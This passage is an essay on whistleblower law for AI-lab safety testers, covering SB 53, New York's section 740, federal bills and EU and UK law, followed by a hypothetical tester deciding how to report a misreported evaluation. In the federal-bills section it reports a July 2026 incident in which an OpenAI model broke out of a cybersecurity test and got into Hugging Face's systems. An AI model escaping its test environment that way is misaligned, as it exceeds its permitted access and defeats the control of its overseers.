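The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a lab's employees can't use it against the lab, whether or not reporting is their job. But judges have reached a similar result for some private employees by interpreting employment statutes. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director had warned that her company might be breaking wage law. Because watching for such breaches was her job, a federal appeals court held that the law would protect her only if she had stepped outside that role, for example by taking a position against the company. Lawyers call this requirement the "manager rule".

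Federal courts have since divided over the rule. In 2012 another appeals court applied it to a manager at Sears who had investigated a harassment complaint. The Fourth Circuit rejected it for discrimination cases in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015). That case concerned a counsellor whose job was to help a hospital's staff and whose employer thought he had taken an employee's side. In a wage case the same year, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asked instead whether the employer had fair notice that the employee was complaining about a breach of the law. An employee's job matters under that test, because a tester who sends memos about dangers every week has to make clear when he is using one to accuse the lab of something.

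The case most like that of the lab's tester comes from New Jersey. Joel Lippman, a doctor, was a vice president at the medical device maker Ethicon and sat on a board that assessed whether its products were safe. He argued that the company should recall or withhold some of them, and Ethicon dismissed him in 2006. The trial judge rejected his claim because raising such concerns was his job. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court held that New Jersey's whistleblower law protects "watchdog" employees like everyone else, since it found nothing in the statute that excluded people because of their duties. It also rejected a lower court's requirement that such employees first exhaust every internal channel.

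The Labor Department's review board reached the same conclusion in 2010 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board held that the Act can protect an internal auditor's reports even though auditors are paid to make them. Otherwise the Act would be of little use, since auditors and accountants are the people most likely to notice false accounts. But the Act covers only reports of fraud, mainly fraud on investors. A tester could use it to report that the lab had misled shareholders about a model's danger, but not to report the danger alone. Congress went further in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which expressly protects employees who report money laundering to their employer as part of their job.

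Congress has been less generous with rewards. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects in a large case, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports awards of more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. But under the SEC's rules, employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit generally can't claim an award for what they learn through that work. There are three exceptions: when disclosure is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, when the company is obstructing an investigation, and when 120 days have passed since the employee told a supervisor or a suitable senior officer. The SEC made its first award to such an employee, of more than $300,000, in 2014. The restriction applies only to awards and doesn't affect protection from retaliation. It is also a sensible answer to the worry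 about duty speech, because it gives the company a fair chance to act on what it paid to find out and lets the employee seek an award if the company fails to act.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who report a suspected violation of law "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Those words took effect in January 2014, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* adds that many California courts had already read the section that way.

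The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023) that a report can be a protected disclosure even if the recipient already has the information. In that case, a nightclub worker had complained to the owner about unpaid wages, which the owner already knew about. A lab therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the tester disclosed nothing because the managers had already read the results.

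The tester's difficulty in California is therefore with what they are reporting. Section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of law, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any law.

### California's law for AI safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fills part of that gap. It limits the contracts of staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. It also forbids AI developers to punish these "covered employees" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. This reverses the manager rule by giving employees additional protection because finding danger is their job.

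SB 53 doesn't repeat the words about job duties from section 1102.5, and a lab could argue that legislators left them out on purpose, to exclude reports that employees make as part of their jobs. That would be a strange reading, since the Act protects reports to a superior by people whose job is to report such risks to their superiors. Excluding those reports would leave very little for that part of the Act to cover.

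It is less clear which employees the definition includes, a question the Institute for Law & AI examines in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes loss of property, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risks. The tester would qualify on any of these readings, but an alignment researcher who happens to see the same results might not. That researcher couldn't be sure of being covered until a court decided, probably after the researcher had been dismissed.

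The Act doesn't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models, or the organisations that carry out outside evaluations. If a lab responds to an unwelcome finding by ending METR's access, METR has no claim under the Act. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A broader law would also have had drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, pointed out that developers might need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements to protect contractors and third parties.

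The Act sets a high threshold for a catastrophe. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It must also involve expert-level help with the weapons the Act lists, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping control. A tester who estimated 49 deaths would have no protection under this part of the Act, and neither would one who foresaw hundreds of deaths across separate incidents, each too small to count. Testers seldom have numbers this precise, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because they can't tell whether they are protected.

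Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical lab whose evaluators find that users could get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple infrastructure. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, then misrepresents the test results in public. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was doubtful whether an employee who told the government would have had any legal remedy. Under SB 53, the danger itself probably still wouldn't be grounds for a protected report, since people would be directing the attacks and the damage might be below $1 billion. The lie might be, because the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to make them about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a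 breach of those rules to the authorities, whether or not they belong to the safety team.

A duty to disclose arises when a lab cites a review whose finding it has overruled. The law protects a tester who reports the lab's statement to an official if the risk is catastrophic and the statement is materially misleading. The lab doesn't break the rule against misleading statements if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so managers who honestly disagreed with the tester would have a defence. The tester could still be protected, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation.

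SB 53 also makes cases easier to win. The employee has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence when deciding whether to do so. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the Act's other rules.

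Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone who uses it gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for those accused in them. The directors therefore learn of a concern even if the compliance team closes it. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Act might not protect someone who sent an honest but poorly supported report if the developer identified them, which might be easy because few people see any particular result.

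California's attorney general can sue a lab for breaking SB 53 but, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, has no clear mandate to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law. The Act does let the attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

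### What labs have to report themselves

Because so much protection depends on a violation of law, a lab's legal duties help determine what its staff can safely report. According to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no federal law generally requires an AI company to disclose dangerous behaviour it discovers in a model. But listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state has a law about breaches of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety. These rules might not cover a worrying test result that involves no breach, investor or injured customer.

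Besides incident reports, California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. The summary must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. If the lab left the tester's adverse result out of the published summary, the omission might be a violation, and the tester could report it under section 1102.5. The lab may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger the public, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

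New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents from 1 January 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill that would have the US defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Each new duty on a lab would protect more reports about that lab, even if legislators intended only to regulate the company.

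When protection depends on a company's promises, the company can weaken it by promising less. For this reason, Bullock and Arnold's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) opposed a suggestion that whistleblowers should be protected only when a risk also violated company policy. SB 53 has no such general limit, but it makes breaches of a lab's framework reportable, so staff at a lab with a strict framework can report more than staff at a lab with a vague one.

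### New York

New York protects reports of danger much more widely. Section 740 of its Labor Law, rewritten effective January 2022, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry. It protects them when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Serious harm to one person can be enough, according to the Institute for Law & AI; the danger needn't threaten 50. The section also covers reports made as part of the job, so an employer can't rely on the duty-speech argument.

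The law protects employees who report to a supervisor or to a public body, a term that includes legislators, regulators, courts and the police. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. This isn't required if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, if the employee reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence, or if the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. In any case, the lab's tester has already told the managers.

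The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection of its own. It will still help whistleblowers, because section 740 also covers reports of lawbreaking, which will include violations of the Act.

In September 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal. The appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge, named no company, and let people report anonymously (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Laguerre's *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (2026) also emphasised that the reports would be confidential. On 17 November James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. A separate office in the Department of Financial Services will register developers and oversee their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney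 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The appeal is open to more people than New York's law clearly protects. A tester who works in San Francisco can use the portal, but is employed under California law. For reports of catastrophic danger, SB 53 lists California's attorney general and federal authorities as recipients, but not other states' officials. Section 1102.5 is more helpful if the tester reports a breach of law, because it covers reports to any "government or law enforcement agency". A tester in California who reports a danger that involves no breach of law would take a real risk by sending the report to New York's officials instead of California's.

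Illinois, like New York, protects reports of dangers that break no law, though Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception. The Illinois statute, which Bullock and Arnold cite, covers reports based on a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Two lab employees on the same team who have read the same results may therefore have different protection if they work in offices in different states.

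### Federal law and the bills before Congress

No federal statute specifically protects AI workers who report dangers. They must rely largely on laws written for particular industries, such as the one Bullock and Arnold cite for railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Bommasani and colleagues noted that private employees generally have weaker protection than public ones, which is a problem because private companies build most AI models.

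They also noted that when the government buys AI from a company, some public-sector protections may extend to the company's staff. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, forbids contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a similar statute covers defence contractors. The protection applies to reports made to members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract, and managers responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. Several labs have sold models to federal agencies. It is uncertain how far a court would apply the statute to a danger unconnected with the work the government bought, since the law exists to protect federal contracts, but it may still protect a tester whose lab has such a contract.

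The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would make the law much clearer. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security weakness that might let someone steal a model's weights. They would be protected even if what they reported broke no law. The Act would cover reports to appropriate government officials and to people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold think highly speculative fears probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

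Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. SB 53 lists a model's escape from control, but a break-in at one company would probably fall short of its threshold for a catastrophe. The federal bill requires only that the danger be substantial and specific. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe.

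In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. A draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August, and the original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

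### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers a wider range of people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, volunteers, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. It has no exception for people who report risks as part of their job. Each member state has put the directive into its own law.

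The directive is narrower in what it lets people report. A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, although "breach" includes conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A lab that released a model without dealing adequately with a known weapons risk might therefore be breaking EU law even if it complied with California's.

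Staff can report internally or go straight to a competent authority, which for general-purpose models includes the EU's AI Office. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the office's dedicated whistleblowing channel, call it the first in the world to specialise in AI. The directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. A researcher in OpenAI's Dublin office could rely on these rules. Someone employed in California would find it much harder to enforce a European right against an American employer.

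Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 has the broadest definition of a protected disclosure. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show, for example, that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. The danger can come from lawful activity, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but generally not volunteers or the genuinely self-employed. Google DeepMind's staff in London are covered. The Act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

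The conditions become stricter the further a disclosure goes beyond the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs little more than the reasonable belief to be protected. A worker who tells a regulator is protected if the government has listed that regulator for the subject and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so a tester would have to find a listed body whose remit covers the danger.

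A worker who discloses to anyone else must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. In judging whether it was reasonable, an employment tribunal considers who received the information and how serious the problem was. Normally the worker must already have told the employer or the regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence, but this requirement does not apply if the problem is exceptionally serious.

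### The same report to four recipients

Suppose the tester reasonably believes that the model would give expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds of people, and that releasing the model would break no law. The table shows what protection the tester would have in each place, assuming that the law there covers the tester's job and that the lab hasn't authorised anyone to contact outsiders.

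| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 (in force) | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes, if it is the state attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| New York section 740 (in force) | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| US law on federal contractors (in force) | Perhaps, if the manager investigates misconduct | Perhaps, if it is a listed federal official | No | No |
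| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive with the AI Act (in force) | Only if the release defeats the purpose of EU law | Only if the release defeats the purpose of EU law | Unclear | Only if the release defeats the purpose of EU law, and under further conditions |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act (in force) | Yes | Yes, if listed for the subject | Yes, under conditions | Yes, under stricter scrutiny |

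If the lab has also broken a law, section 1102.5 protects the reports to the manager and the regulator, and the European entries depend much less on how a court reads the AI Act. The American entries for the evaluator and the newspaper do not change.

On its wording, the EU directive could, oddly, give a tester firmer protection for going to a newspaper than for privately asking an outside evaluator such as METR to check a result. The directive covers reports inside the organisation, reports to an authority, and public disclosures. A private call to METR is none of these, though a European court might find a way to protect it. The British Act avoids this problem because its last category includes any recipient, and a tribunal can take into account that an expert bound to secrecy is a safer choice than a reporter.

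### Whether the law should protect going to the press

EU law protects whistleblowers who disclose a breach publicly in either of two situations. The first is when they have already reported it to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it properly, for instance because the authority is colluding with the employer.

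Ganz and Koch accept that this is international best practice, but in their July 2026 guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative they advise against seeking it in the United States, where they say it is unprecedented.

The law sometimes protects employees who disclose risks to the press. Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The government dismissed him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover his disclosure because a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden it. MacLean was a public employee, but in 1982 a federal court in Kansas also protected a private construction company's worker who had spoken to a newspaper about safety at work.

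Still, Ganz and Koch are right about the usual pattern for private employees. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the computer-system controls they were employed to check. Boeing dismissed them, and the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because the Act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press. The lab's tester would probably fare no better under SB 53, which also limits protection to listed recipients.

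Ganz and Koch's advice is about what legislators are likely to accept, and they ask for a great deal elsewhere. They want legislators to:

- protect duty speech without subjecting it to heightened scrutiny, as federal law does for investigators;
- cover any danger to public health and safety, however it might come about;
- protect contractors, evaluation organisations, board members, applicants and people who help a whistleblower;
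- presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation;
- set fines as a share of revenue, and allow criminal penalties for managers who retaliate; and
- give the agencies that receive reports enough technical expertise to assess them.

If a bill with these provisions also protected leaks to the press, the labs could easily attack it. The lab's tester would benefit more from the provisions covering speech that is part of the job and dangers that break no law than from a right to call a newspaper. So the advice is probably good tactics, but it doesn't settle whether protecting public disclosure would be a good idea if it could pass.

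The strongest reason to protect public disclosure is that the official recipients may be unable to act. If no agency has power over a lawful release, an employee can follow every approved step and change nothing. The EU's three-month limit addresses this problem. It also answers much of the worry about false alarms, since an authority will usually have had the chance to examine the claim before it reaches the newspapers.

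On the other hand, details of a dangerous ability can't be recalled once a newspaper has printed them, and they are no safer to publish after three months of official silence. An agency may also have stayed quiet because it investigated and found nothing wrong. The second European route is riskier still. It lets the whistleblower decide that the danger is too urgent to wait for an official, and leaves a court to decide years later whether that was reasonable. Employees who can't predict the court's decision are unlikely to feel protected.

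A narrower rule would avoid most of this. If a regulator failed to respond in time, the law could protect a public statement that the lab had overruled an adverse finding, but not publication of the finding's technical details. Such a statement would correct a false assurance and give legislators something to ask about. The public still couldn't judge whether the tester was right, and the lab would no doubt say the tester was wrong. An outside evaluator could check, but neither the American statutes nor the guide adds evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

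### Duties that the law leaves punishable

When a reviewer has a duty to take an overruled finding to an outsider who can check it, the law sometimes protects them for doing so. A tester in California who finds a catastrophic risk of a listed kind can report it to the attorney general, and can also report the lab if it then misleads the public about that risk. In these cases, testers can no longer cite a lack of legal protection as a reason to stay silent.

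In other cases, legal protection matches the duty to disclose much less well. Suppose the tester expects the model to help people commit crimes that would kill about 30 people in total. The managers and the board have considered the finding and decided to go ahead, while the lab still tells customers that independent experts test its models. The tester may well have a duty to disclose. But the risk is too small for SB 53, whose rule about misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the lab's framework. Unless the lab has broken some other law, perhaps the one against deceiving consumers, California lets it dismiss the tester for telling any official. A colleague in the New York office could report the same danger and be protected.

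Outside testers have less protection. A contractor hired by a lab to assess a model may have the clearest public-interest role of anyone, but in California neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects them unless a court decides they were really an employee.

A tester may report a finding to the attorney general and get no result. The attorney general can't stop the release, the lab won't correct its statements, and the one person able to check the finding works for an outside evaluator. The tester may have a duty to tell that person too, but the law protects only the first disclosure, and the lab may dismiss the tester for the second. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust, though they dispute its account.

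Some mismatch between the disclosures the law protects and those a person ought to make is unavoidable. Legislators list recipients so that employees and companies can know in advance what is protected. Moral duties aren't limited to a fixed list, and a statute that protected every disclosure a person ought to make would leave judges to decide which those were. Britain's test of reasonableness comes closest to such a statute, and a worker there can't be certain of winning until the tribunal has ruled.

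Legislators left the press off these lists partly because companies have real secrets and some information is dangerous. A tester who tells someone not on the list should have an answer to both concerns. But the omission of a recipient is weak evidence that telling that recipient would be wrong. Similarly, California's legislators set their threshold at 50 deaths or injuries to confine a new law to extreme cases, which doesn't imply that companies are entitled to keep smaller harms private.

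The law does change what a tester risks by doing the right thing. A tester who would lose a visa, a salary and a career for an unprotected report has a much better excuse for silence than one whose report would have been protected. Gaps in the law don't excuse the employer. A lab that dismisses a tester for a justified warning wrongs the tester even if the dismissal is lawful, and any lab could close most of these gaps for its own staff by promising in their contracts not to punish them for confidentially telling a regulator or a named evaluator about a serious danger.

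## Deciding whether, to whom and how much to disclose

Until labs make such promises, an employee with an alarming result has to decide what to do with it, usually in a hurry and often in poor condition to make decisions. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* cites a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half of whom reported health problems brought on by stress, such as insomnia and panic attacks. It helps to settle the order of steps beforehand: checking the facts, asking whether the job calls for one's own judgment, raising the matter internally, taking legal advice, choosing a recipient, and deciding how much to reveal, while keeping a record from the start.

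Suppose Ruth tests models for a lab that has published a danger threshold. The lab will treat a model as dangerous if it at least doubles the share of untrained people who can complete a harmless laboratory exercise that needs some of the same skills as making a chemical weapon. Ruth gives a model to 20 volunteers and only a search engine to another 20. Twelve succeed with the model and five without it, so the model has multiplied the success rate by 2.4. Her managers notice that five of the twelve had studied some chemistry. They drop those five, which lowers the figure to 1.9, and draft an announcement that the model is below the threshold, which they plan to publish in three weeks.

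### How sure Ruth can be

Ruth should start with the managers' objection, because they may be right. The threshold concerns untrained people, so dropping the chemists is fair, provided the lab drops them from both groups. Ruth finds that three people in the search-engine group had also studied chemistry, and two of them had succeeded. Without those three, the figure rises to 2.6, which an outsider with the data could confirm in an afternoon.

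She still has only a few dozen volunteers, so luck could explain much of the difference. If she favours no answer in advance, a rough calculation gives about a two in three chance that the model's true effect is above the threshold. Suppose she repeats the exercise with 100 new volunteers in each group, and 58 succeed with the model and 23 without it. The two trials together would raise the chance to about nine in ten. If only 35 succeeded with the model, she could drop the matter with a fairly clear conscience.

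Ruth also has to make sure that she tested the version the lab will release. According to AIWI, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. Ruth could make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk, because if the final version has a new filter, her result may apply only to a model that no customer will use.

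Ganz and Koch propose that the law protect a belief that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. Ruth can apply that test by asking such a person. If she trusts nobody at the lab, she can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An expert who hasn't seen the data can tell her whether her method is sound, but not whether she applied it properly.

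Checking can go on forever, especially for someone who would rather not act. Ruth should write down which results would change her mind, and stop checking once it is too late to get any of them before the announcement.

### Whether the judgment is hers

Ruth's job is plainly a public-interest role, so she doesn't have to defer to the managers about the result. A colleague in sales who came across the same spreadsheet should normally take it to Ruth's team and let them interpret it.

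Her role covers the finding but not the decision to release, which the lab's framework may leave to executives. People in her position can easily go from saying that the announcement is false to saying that the release is wrong, which is much harder to defend.

A lab can also distort this step by redefining the job afterwards. If the managers tell Ruth that she only ran the exercise and that interpreting the results was always their job, she should compare this claim with her job description and with what the lab has told the public about its evaluators.

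### An internal report with a date for an answer

Ruth can keep her internal report short. She should give the figures, explain that the managers dropped chemists from one group only, quote the sentence in the draft that she thinks is false, and say what would satisfy her. She should also ask for an answer by a particular day. Ten days is reasonable, because with three weeks left it gives her time to go to the board or a regulator.

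Ganz and Koch recommend that a lab's internal reporting channel answer to the board rather than to executives or company lawyers, and that it send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Monthly updates suit a long investigation, but Ruth might get her first one after the announcement.

There are good reasons to report internally first. The managers may know something that Ruth doesn't, and they can correct a draft faster than anybody else and without exposing a secret. In all six cases of named technology whistleblowers that AIWI has documented, the person tried internal channels first. Of the 30 well-known whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office*, half first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside the organisation. This sample makes internal reporting look less effective than it is, because people seldom become well known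 for reporting a problem that their company then fixes quietly.

If the lab corrects the announcement, Ruth should stop. She should probably also stop if it publishes both figures and explains why it prefers the lower one. A request for more time is acceptable only if the lab also delays the announcement. The most common failure is a polite reply that doesn't address the figures, which she should treat as a refusal. She can shorten or skip this step if the announcement is due tomorrow or she has good reason to think that somebody will destroy the data.

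### Protest without disclosure

If the lab refuses, Ruth can still do several things that reveal no secrets.

The mildest option is a recorded dissent. Ruth asks the lab to file her objection with the test results and to show it to whoever approves the announcement. She risks little by doing this, and no executive can later claim that everyone agreed. But the public won't learn about her objection if the file stays inside the company.

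She can also refuse to sign off. If the lab's rules require her signature, the announcement cannot go out until somebody changes the text or the rules. If her signature is not required, the lab can go ahead without it, but it will have to account internally for why its own evaluator refused.

Resigning with a public explanation goes further. Jack Poulson tried for about a month to get answers inside Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was building for China, before he resigned. AIWI thinks his resignation and public disclosures helped end the project. Ruth could say that she left because she disagreed with how the lab planned to describe its safety tests. That would reveal no data, but the lab might argue that the disagreement was confidential, and reporters would know to ask about the tests. She can resign only once, however, and she would lose her salary, her access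 to later results and possibly her visa.

An open letter is safer because many people sign it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They could ask for this without revealing anything about a particular model. Such a letter suits concerns about where the whole industry is heading. It would not help Ruth much, because the people who rely on her lab's announcement would still believe it.

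### Legal advice and the risk of reprisal

AIWI advises insiders to see a specialist lawyer before they raise anything, even internally. A lawyer matters most before an external disclosure, but Ruth should call one before she sends her report. She needs her own lawyer, since the lab's lawyers represent the lab. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take such cases for free. The lawyer can tell her how to handle documents and whom she can tell with legal protection, which depends on where she works.

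A good lawyer may well advise silence, because that is usually safest for the client. Ruth should treat this advice as information about what she could lose by disclosing, and decide for herself whether to take the risk.

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer reprisal vary widely. In the first large Australian study of public servants, 22% of the whistleblowers surveyed said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly, and the rest said they were treated well or the same as before (Crime and Corruption Commission, 2007). *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, from IBAC, an anti-corruption agency in Victoria, reports that the proportion treated badly changed little over the next decade. Yet according to Oxford Political Review, about four in five Australian public servants who blow the whistle suffer for it. Surveys differ in whom they count as whistleblowers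 and what they count as reprisal, and a study that includes routine reports to a manager will find a lower rate of reprisal.

Among the 30 well-known cases, employers or others retaliated in 57–67%. The range reflects cases where the sources are inconclusive. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and reprisal helps make a case notable, so these figures are probably too high for an ordinary report but may be about right for one that reaches the newspapers.

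An assigned role may give some protection. In a later Australian study that covered companies too, ordinary employees who reported wrongdoing fared worse than managers and governance staff (compliance, audit and similar work), according to the trade magazine HRM. But rank may also have protected the managers, and Ruth has only the role. Winning in court doesn't undo all the harm, either. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI says he is still out of work.

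### The narrowest recipient who can act

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four qualities a government body needs in order to receive safety information from AI companies. It must keep secrets secure, understand what it receives, have the power and resources to respond, and be independent. They wrote about reports from companies, but an employee can use the same list.

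| Recipient | Keeps secrets | Understands the result | Can act on it | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Usually | Perhaps with expert help | Yes, against a false statement | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Usually | Yes | Only by advising others | Mostly, unless the lab pays it |
| Rival lab | Unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Newspaper | Not once it publishes | Varies | Only through public pressure | Yes |

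Ruth should start with the attorney general and suggest an outside evaluator who could check the figures. If the lab offers the model in Europe, she could also consider reporting to the EU AI Office. AIWI says its channel accepts anonymous reports from anyone who got the information through their work, including contractors.

Kolt and colleagues would let labs share evidence of dangerous abilities only with other labs that contribute information, and only under agreed security rules. An employee who emails a competitor can't impose those conditions.

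A narrow disclosure fails when the recipient does nothing. Agencies can be badly overloaded. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* cites an estimate that the SEC has 30–50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. Ruth should put the date of the announcement in the first line of her report, ask for an acknowledgement, and decide in advance how long she will wait before she tries somebody else.

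### Information that is dangerous to publish

In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg say that probably only four governments had known it, and all four had kept it secret (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it more important to break the secrecy that kept nuclear policy in the hands of a few officials. They could have argued against that secrecy without publishing the mechanism, though fewer people would have listened.

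In Ruth's case, the prompts and answers that helped the volunteers correspond to the mechanism. The attorney general needs only her claim that the announcement contradicts the tests, and the figures that support that claim. The prompts can stay at the lab, where an official can demand them and have an expert read them securely. If Ruth ever speaks publicly, she can contradict the announcement with the claim alone.

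Even the bare claim is somewhat dangerous, because criminals can learn from it which model to try. It does the least harm before the release, when they can't use the model yet. After the release, Ruth should give officials time to get safeguards added before she says anything publicly.

Ruth shouldn't rely only on her own sense of what is safe to reveal, or on that of friends who share her alarm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes how scientists who did risky experiments on flu viruses defended them with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those methods work for ordinary research but weren't designed for research that carries a small chance of catastrophe. Someone who knows about chemical weapons and has no stake in the dispute should read Ruth's text first.

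A disclosure can also be too cautious. If Ruth says only that she is "concerned about testing", the lab can agree that testing matters and change nothing. She could instead tell an official that the managers dropped chemists from one group and not the other. This is an ideal fact to disclose because anyone with the data can check it and it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

### Keeping a record

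Ruth should keep dated notes of what she found, whom she told and what they answered, including the points that count against her. If the lab dismisses her, she will have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and a judge will find notes made at the time more persuasive than her memory two years later. The notes also help her to be fair, because people in a long dispute tend to remember their opponents as less reasonable than they were.

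A record that contains the lab's files can do harm. Copying results to a personal drive may breach her contract, and it gives the lab a lawful reason to dismiss her, so she should ask her lawyer what she may keep. She should also assume the lab can read anything on its machines. AIWI, relying on press reports, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team connected to staff email, documents and Slack messages to work out who had access to leaked information.

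### Many people deciding alone

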